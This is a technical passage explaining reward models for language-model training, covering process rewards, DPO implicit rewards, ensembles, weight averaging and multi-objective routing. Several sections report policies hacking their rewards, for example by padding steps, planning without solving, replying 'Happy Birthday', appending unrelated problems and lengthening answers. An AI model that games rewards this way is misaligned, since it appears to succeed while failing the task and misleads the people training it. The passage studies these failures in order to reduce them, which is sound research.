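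*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from different sources, using ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Human labels gave the best result with the least data (264,000 examples). Labels from a prompted language model came second, and completion-based labels came last despite having the largest dataset. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, completion-based labels did best and human labels worst. That makes some sense, since picking a correct final answer is closer to what completions measure.

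More recent work tries to label steps without human annotators or known answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own marking on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Labelling 64,000 solutions this way takes about a million checks. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

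### Step scores in selection and in training

Step scores have a fairly clear advantage in choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues had reward models select from up to 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems. The process model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the outcome model 72.4%. Because the two models had different training data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods, with the large process model supplying all the step labels. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. The researchers did not train a policy on the scores.

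Results from policy training are less clear. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three policies. They compared it with an automatic check of the final answer, and with a combination of the two in which only a tenth of the problems had the check. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run.

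| Policy | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Step scores alone worked about as well as answer checks and reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. Combining them did better, but the average of 53.3 slightly overstates the benefit. Nearly all of the lead comes from AMC23, a small competition set where the combined method scored 82.5 and each of the others scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, its lead over answer checks averages 0.6 points. For the other two policies, the combination's gains are spread more evenly.

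Rahman and colleagues compared learned outcome and process models more directly by training both from the same 14-billion-parameter backbone on the same problems. A policy trained with the outcome model averaged 33.5% on three mathematics tests, and one trained with the process model averaged 34.0%. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so the half-point difference means very little. When the process model wrote a justification before judging each step, the average rose to 41.1%, compared with 38% when the reward came from checking answers against the true ones.

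But in this comparison the policy received only the model's final judgement of the answer. When Rahman and colleagues also used the step judgements to assign credit, the best method reached 44.0%. This method cancels the update for any step whose judgement disagrees with that of the whole answer. In Maya's problem, where the answer is wrong, the faulty subtraction would still get a penalty but the correct multiplication would not.

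A very small model may benefit more from feedback on steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school problems. Instead of a learned reward model, they used a rule that compared the model's calculations with a reference solution. Rewarding only steps gave 63.7% accuracy, and rewarding only final answers gave 53.8%, though the step reward contained more information because it drew on the whole reference solution. However, on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the answer-trained model, even though the paper's abstract describes the step-trained reasoning as more valid. A mix of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% well-formed solutions.

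### How policies exploit step scores

Scoring more parts of an answer gives a policy more ways to earn reward without solving the problem. One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues tried gave 60% of the weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. Under this reward, a wrong answer with two good steps out of three earns 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. If the policy splits the two good steps into nine trivial ones, nine of the ten steps are correct and the same wrong answer earns 0.36. The policy did learn to pad its solutions, and one problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy packed its whole solution into a single step.

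Cheng and colleagues traced a different failure to the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. A step's credit is normally its own reward plus all later rewards. If the three steps of Maya's answer have rewards of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7, their credits are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.7, so training encourages the two good steps and hardly discourages the mistake. In the experiments, opening steps that planned the solution scored well and attempts to carry it out were more likely to score badly, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

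The remedy gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's reward, and gives later steps zero. The credits in the example become −0.8, −0.8 and 0. This penalizes the correct first step, but it removes the incentive to accumulate easy rewards. The runs with step scores in the table above all use this rule. It delayed reward hacking without preventing it. At step 270 of a run with step scores alone, the policy's true accuracy fell sharply while its reward rose, because it had begun to give replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The process model scores each step from the text so far, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

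*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that edit video. When the weight on the step reward was constant, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

Policies can also exploit outcome models. When Rahman and colleagues removed their formatting rules, policies learned to append an unrelated problem they could already solve, and the reward models gave these answers full marks. This happened within 50 to 100 training steps with the step-judging models and after about 400 with the outcome model.

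### The implicit reward in DPO

Liu and colleagues suggest one reason why process models don't clearly win in reinforcement learning, which is that much of the information in step labels can be recovered from labels on whole answers. DPO provides a way to do this without any reward head. The derivation starts from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, now written with its normalising constant $Z(x)$:

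$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$, the sum over all possible answers, depends only on the prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

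Any language model paired with a reference model defines an implicit reward for an answer, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model to its probability under the reference. For example, if the reference is the model before training, training has made an answer $e^5$ (about 150) times as likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer's reward is 0.5.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward also splits into a score for every token:

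$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training has made the model less likely to write "6" after "20 − 12 =", that token gets a negative score. This requires no token labels, but the loss constrains only the sum of the token scores, so a low score may fall on the wrong token. PRIME, a method described by Liu and colleagues, keeps updating such a model during policy training and combines its token scores with answer checks. The PRIME model averaged 48.9 on the benchmarks of Cheng and colleagues, close to the 48.3 they got with answer checks alone.

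### Implicit reward or reward head

The implicit reward and a reward head can share the same backbone, data and loss, but earlier studies found that the implicit kind tended to generalise worse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause. They trained both kinds from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on general chat preferences and on mathematics, and measured preference accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

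| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

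The implicit reward did worst when the wording changed but the kind of task didn't. In a simpler test to isolate this effect, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four handwritten replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then paraphrased all eight. Models with a reward head still ranked every pair correctly, while implicit reward models ranked about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed their rankings of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

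Their explanation follows a single training update. If the backbone is held fixed, an update on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ changes a reward head's score for some new answer $y$ in proportion to

$$h_y \cdot (h_{y_c} - h_{y_r})$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of each answer. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. Hidden states capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase usually moves in the same direction as the original.

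For the implicit reward, the update also depends on which tokens the answers share. Suppose the chosen reply begins with "Certainly" and a paraphrase begins with "Sure". Both words are plausible in that position, and the probabilities must add up to one, so making "Certainly" more likely tends to make "Sure" less likely. The paraphrase can therefore lose reward even though it means the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case of a fixed backbone and one-token answers, the implicit reward never gets above 50% accuracy on answers made of unseen tokens, while a reward head can generalise to them if the hidden states are well organised. The proof needs those simplifications, but the effect also appeared in experiments that trained all the weights on full-length answers.

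They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised 99.3% of unseen cases correctly, compared with 98.0% for the reward head, but it couldn't generate any valid routes. Training the reward head on every token's hidden state, or removing the reference model from the implicit reward, did not explain the gap either.

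Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain why the implicit reward did ten points better when chat-trained models were tested on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. They didn't train policies with either kind of reward model, but they found that reward heads separated answers by wider margins after adjusting for scale. Earlier theoretical work links wider margins to faster policy training.

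## Ensembles and weight averaging

Two reward models trained on the same preference data, differing only in their random seeds, can reach the same preference accuracy on familiar answers and still score an unfamiliar answer very differently. A developer who has only one of these models can't tell an inflated score from a deserved one. If several models score the answer and only one overrates it, their scores will disagree. An ensemble therefore scores each answer with several reward models and uses a fixed rule to combine their scores into a single reward.

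In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far such models diverge. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 16 new summaries, they ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained model, and 40% if they didn't.

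### Three ways to combine the scores

The rules in common use come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. For $k$ reward models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, they are the mean, the worst case, and an uncertainty-weighted score that subtracts a multiple of the variance:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

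Suppose three reward models score two stories about a bear. Story A is ordinary. Story B repeats its last sentence nine times, and model 1 overrates repetition.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Story B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The mean ranks the repetitive story first, because one large error outweighs two sensible scores. The other two rules rank story A first, though the third rule's result depends on its coefficient $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, story B gets 1.18 and ranks first again. A suitable $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Some later work avoids this by subtracting the standard deviation instead.

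The minimum has a different weakness, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. If model 2 scores every bear story ten points lower than the other models do, the ranking by the mean doesn't change, but model 2 alone determines the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls all the models towards the same zero.

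### Results with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a gold-reward experiment like Gao and colleagues', in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, so the models differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main proxies had 44 million.

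In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. Gold reward has no fixed zero, so the size of these percentages is hard to interpret. With noisy labels, gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the mean, but not when they were combined using the minimum or a variance penalty.

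Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that some of the models overrated, which may be why the conservative rules helped. Four models did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

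### Errors that all members share

The results were less encouraging with human preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In the first, which takes less compute, all members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds. In the second, each member is pretrained separately, with a seed that sets its initial weights and its sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, so members that start from the same pretrained model probably keep many of the same features and make many of the same errors.

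When one 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble built on one pretrained model would therefore underestimate how much its members overrate the answers they select.

The next table gives the share of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary sample from the policy, as judged by a larger reward model. The share was 85.3% when a single reward model picked the best summary.

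| Rule | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The choice of members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores, and the plain mean did best. Coste and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but their proxy reward models were tiny, a quarter of the labels were wrong in the noisy version, and they searched through far more samples. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation tests, the conservative rules also did slightly better with the smallest reward models, where random error is probably larger.

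Under PPO, using different pretraining seeds usually helped as well, but it did not eliminate overoptimisation. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score the larger model gave from −0.34 to −0.82, even for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. The larger model's scores may also have been too high, because it was trained on the same preference data. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on that data, detected more reward hacking.

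The researchers also looked for specific reward hacks. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after PPO roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made mistakes less likely. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds rewarded all of these habits. If people slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, every member can learn that longer is better, and the data contains no summaries long enough to correct this. The members then extrapolate in the same direction, so their agreement is not evidence that their scores are accurate.

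### How much more members can help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into a formula. If each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance only to 0.6 of a single model's, about the same as averaging 1.7 independent models. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5, which is the reduction two independent models would give.

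The expected disagreement among the models, measured as the variance of their scores, is

$$\sigma^2\, \frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

provided that they share a common zero for each prompt. The two expressions add up to $\sigma^2$, so for models of a given quality, less disagreement means more error in the mean. At a correlation of 0.9, five models have a disagreement of just 0.08 and an error variance of 0.92. A developer who took their consensus as reassurance would have it backwards.

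Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the models' scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates long summaries by one point. The scores would be exactly the same if long summaries really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as fresh human judgements or an automatic check.

They also bound how much the selected answer's score can overstate its quality under best-of-n. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the models' constant offsets for the prompt average to zero, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v \log n}$, where $v$ is the variance of the combined error. For 64 samples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this limit is 2.9 for a single model and 2.2 for five models with a correlation of 0.5. Adding more such models cannot lower it below 2.0.

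*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for trained policies. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the gold reward of a policy trained on $n$ of them approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many models. If the models share flawed preferences, the gold reward stops short of that value.

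### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of three reward models with 7 billion parameters each has 21 billion parameters in total, and PPO needs all of them in memory along with the policy. One way to reduce memory use is to choose a single reward model for each query, which a later section covers. Another is to have the members share most of their weights.

The least resource-intensive version puts several reward heads on one backbone. Three heads add only about 12,000 weights to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model three heads and used the minimum of their scores. Under PPO, the gold reward averaged over three runs was similar to that with three complete reward models, and it did not decline as it did with a single reward model. The shared model needed only one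 pass over the training data, compared with three for each complete model. They chose three members because, by their account, earlier work had found no benefit from four or five, although Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth.

The choice of rule matters more here than in a full ensemble. All the heads read the same hidden state $h$, and the mean of several linear heads is itself a linear head:

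$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i^\top h = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\Big)^{\!\top} h$$

After training, a multi-head model that averages its heads' scores computes nothing that an ordinary scalar reward model couldn't. Any advantage must come from how the heads affect the backbone during training. Taking the minimum score instead does add something, because different heads can determine the scores of different answers. But no head can recover whether a claim is true if the hidden state doesn't contain that information.

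In a LoRA ensemble, the members can also differ inside the backbone. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each of three members has its own head and LoRA matrices. Training only these matrices on a plain language model worked poorly, so the researchers first trained the whole backbone on part of the preference data. With best-of-n, the LoRA ensemble did about as well as three separate models. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, policies trained with PPO scored 4.35 using the LoRA ensemble and 4.20 using several heads on a shared backbone.

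The evidence from PPO is weak. The uncertainties on those scores are 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be chance. A third score, 4.16, is labeled as coming from an ensemble of separate models, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that they could not run PPO with such an ensemble, so the score may come from a single reward model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found little difference between the mean and a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

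LoRA members can also be too similar for their disagreement to give a useful warning. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed this in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* and added a term to the training loss to make them more diverse. The term is computed from the members' $A$ matrices, stacked on top of one another. Five identical matrices of rank 16 make a stack of rank 16, while five completely independent ones make a stack of rank 80. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the term rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values) relative to the overall size of the weights.

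During policy training, Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores from the reward and keep the usual KL penalty. They argue that the KL penalty alone can miss bad answers. The KL penalty on an answer depends on how much more likely the policy has become to write it, so an unfamiliar answer that is still improbable may incur almost no penalty. They report that the extra penalty reduced overoptimisation in summarisation and question answering. In question answering, however, the gold model had 3 billion parameters and the reward model had 7 billion. They chose the smaller model as the gold model because it had trained on more preference data.

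### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, go further and reduce the ensemble to a single network. They fine-tune $M$ reward models from the same pretrained model and average each weight across them:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The result takes no more memory or time to run than one reward model. It is not obvious that it should work, since a network's output is a complicated function of its weights. The justification is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. If model $i$ ends at $\phi_0 + \delta_i$, where $\phi_0$ is a common starting point, its score is approximately

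$$r(\phi_0 + \delta_i) \approx r(\phi_0) + \delta_i^\top \nabla r(\phi_0)$$

Averaging these scores gives $r(\phi_0) + \bar\delta^\top \nabla r(\phi_0)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average change in the weights. A single network with the averaged weights $\phi_0 + \bar\delta$ gives the same score, up to terms that depend on the square of the changes.

The approximation fails if the models come from separate pretraining runs. A unit that responds to politeness in one network may respond to length in the other, and averaging their weights would mix unrelated features. The members must therefore share their pretraining as well as their architecture. Ramé and colleagues make them differ by varying the data order, learning rate and dropout, and by starting from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. On unfamiliar summaries, averaging the weights of two models gave almost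 the same accuracy as averaging their scores. *Merge and Guide* (2025) similarly found that merging two value models, which guide a language model while it writes an answer, gave nearly the same trade-off between objectives as combining their predictions. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges the trained experts inside one reward model into an ordinary network.

Weight averaging also seems to resist bad labels. WARM flipped a quarter of the training labels and found that the weight average reproduced fewer of the false labels than the score average did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. In the paper's simplified two-layer model, averaging scores multiplies a feature's contribution by $p$, the share of runs that learn it, while averaging weights multiplies it by $p^2$, because the feature has to be present in both layers. A feature that every run learns is unaffected, but one that a fifth of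 the runs learn is multiplied by 0.04 instead of 0.2. Memorising a false label tends to rely on features that few runs learn.

The policy experiments used Reddit summaries, with preference labels from a large PaLM model. A policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Overoptimisation still occurred, but the reward measured by a separate control model peaked later and higher before falling. Averaging ten models delayed the fall further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate.

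These results have two limitations. The PaLM model that judged the policies had also labelled the training data, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes in PaLM's preferences. The researchers also ran the conventional ensemble with only two members to save compute. WARM with two members did better than that ensemble, but the researchers didn't compare the two methods with six members each.

WARM also lacks two advantages of an ordinary ensemble. It outputs one score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalise, and it can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most useful source of diversity. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the averaged model probably will too.

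## Several scores combined according to the prompt

The members of an ensemble all predict the same overall preference, so they can all learn the same shortcut, such as favouring long answers. A multi-objective reward model predicts several qualities of an answer separately, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity, and then combines these scores into the single reward that policy training needs. A developer can check how much of the reward comes from length and reduce that part. The combination can also depend on the prompt, since safety matters more in a question about explosives than in one about fractions.

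### What a binary preference leaves out

Multi-objective models usually learn by the same regression on ratings as some scalar models, but with $k$ ratings per answer and $k$ outputs in the reward head:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W^\top h(x,y) - q \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the end of the answer, $q$ is the list of ratings, and $W$ has one column of weights for each scale.

Some preference datasets began as ratings of this kind. UltraFeedback, for example, contains GPT-4's ratings of answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. To train a Bradley-Terry model on it, developers mark the answer with the higher overall or average rating as chosen and discard the numbers. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pair rated 1 and 5 then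 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

The label also hides trade-offs. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness, and another gets 3 for both. The first wins on average, 3.5 to 3, but the label doesn't record that it was less truthful. Regression keeps this information, but it needs attribute ratings, which cost more to collect than comparisons. Some later designs try to find these attributes in ordinary preference data instead.

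### How ArmoRM computes a score

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B. They froze its backbone and trained a new linear layer with 19 outputs, or about 78,000 weights. The ratings came from eight datasets with different numerical ranges, so they rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1, as they describe in a post about the model. No answer had ratings on all 19 scales, and the loss skipped the missing ones. They kept similar scales separate if different raters had used them, so helpfulness appears twice, once as rated by human annotators and once as rated by GPT-4.

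Most of the outputs turned out to rise with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would favour long answers. The correction subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each predicted rating $\hat q_i$:

$$\hat q_i' = \hat q_i - \lambda_i\, \hat q_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correlation may return on other kinds of answers, including those from a policy in training.

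A router then sets the weights. It is a small network that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. The final score is the weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, \hat q_i'(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

The backbone already computes the prompt's hidden state before it reaches the answer, so the router adds very little computation. Wang, Xiong and colleagues call the design a mixture of experts, although each expert is only one output of a linear layer and has no trained layers of its own.

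The router was trained on ten datasets of ordinary preference pairs, with everything else frozen. Its Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the score gap by a trainable scale, which started at 100. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so without the scale the predicted probability of a preference could not exceed 73%. With a scale of 100, a gap of 0.02 gives a probability of 88%.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers and only three weighted ratings. The safety prompt is a request for how to open a neighbour's locked door, and the mathematics prompt is the problem about Maya's notebooks, whose answer is 4 dollars. The correction subtracts half of the verbosity rating from helpfulness and correctness and leaves safety unchanged. The router weights helpfulness, correctness and safety at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the safety prompt, and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the mathematics prompt.

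| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Verbosity | Score with safety weights | Score with mathematics weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door: gives instructions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Door: refuses, suggests a locksmith | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Notebooks: short and right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Notebooks: long and wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

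The corrected ratings for the instructions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so their score with the safety weights is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The refusal scores much higher, but with the mathematics weights it would score lower than the instructions. On the notebook problem, the right answer scores higher with either set of weights, though the safety weights would reduce its lead from 0.60 to 0.13.

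The router sets the weights from the prompt alone, so a policy can't shift them in its favour by changing its answer. The drawback is that a harmless prompt can receive a harmful answer, and the weight on safety won't rise in response. If the short, right answer to the notebook problem ended with dangerous advice and its safety rating fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its score would drop by only 0.08, and it would still easily beat the wrong answer.

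### What the router added

A fixed weighting of ArmoRM's 19 linear outputs is equivalent to one ordinary reward head, even after the verbosity correction, just as the averaged heads of an ensemble are. ArmoRM is more flexible than a scalar reward model because its router in effect changes that head from prompt to prompt.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested this by learning one fixed set of weights in the same setup. The results are from RewardBench in 2024, and the overall score also counts some older test sets at half weight.

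| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| ArmoRM with the router | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

Ratings with fixed weights added 1.3 points overall, and the router added another 4.1. Most of the router's gain came from Reasoning and from Chat Hard, where the worse answer often looks better at first. The router lowered the score on ordinary chat by 2.5 points. At the time, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as a 340-billion-parameter reward model (89.3) and higher than GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge (84.2), but stronger models overtook it within months. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not train a policy with ArmoRM, so its scores don't directly measure overoptimisation.

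The design was also meant to let people see why an answer scored well, but the paper's demonstration suggests this only partly worked. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the largest coefficient in the final score, 0.20, is for code complexity. Verbosity is next at −0.11, which is negative because of the correction, and instruction following is third at 0.08. The code ratings came from a dataset of programming answers, so it is unclear what that output measures in a list of adjectives. The router was trained only to predict preferences, so its weights don't have to make sense to a person. The predicted ratings were easier to interpret. For helpfulness the model predicted 2.8 where the annotators gave 3, and for verbosity 1.3 where they gave 2.

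A router can also learn its weights from ratings. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, score each preferred answer with several reward models and turn the scores $r_i$ into target weights:

$$w_i^* = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A small network learns to predict these weights from the prompt, and policy training uses its predictions to combine the rewards. The idea is that a preferred answer will be strong in whatever matters for its prompt. But the formula ignores the rejected answer. For the short, right notebook answer in the table, with $\tau = 0.5$, safety would get a weight of 0.37, the same as correctness, even though both notebook answers are equally safe. ArmoRM's router has no such incentive, because a rating on which two answers tie can't help it predict the preference.

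### Training on comparisons and ratings together

ArmoRM's backbone could not learn anything from the ratings, because it was frozen. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, trained the backbone on both kinds of data at once. Their model has an ordinary reward head with weights $w$ and a rating head with weights $W$, and it minimises the sum of the two losses:

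$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w^\top h(x,y_c) - w^\top h(x,y_r)\big) + \lVert W^\top h(x',y') - q \rVert^2$$

The rated answer $y'$ can come from a different dataset from the preference pair. After training, a developer can use the ordinary head alone, the average of the ratings, or the average of both heads.

Comparisons are plentiful but contain little information about why an answer won, so a model may fit them with a shortcut. Training on the scarcer ratings requires the hidden state to represent several qualities separately, and the ordinary head can then use those features too. The many comparisons also improve the hidden states from which the rating head makes its predictions.

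Zhang, Liu and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first bounds the average of the $K$ predicted ratings from below by the ordinary score $r$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat q_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

A higher ordinary score therefore raises the minimum possible average rating, but not necessarily the rating itself, and the bound is loose if $\varepsilon$ is large. By the second theorem, joint training lowers the expected error of both heads, because each task adds information about the shared weights. Both theorems assume that the ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the overall preference. This assumption is reasonable for correctness and coherence, but less so when one objective favours answering and the other favours refusing.

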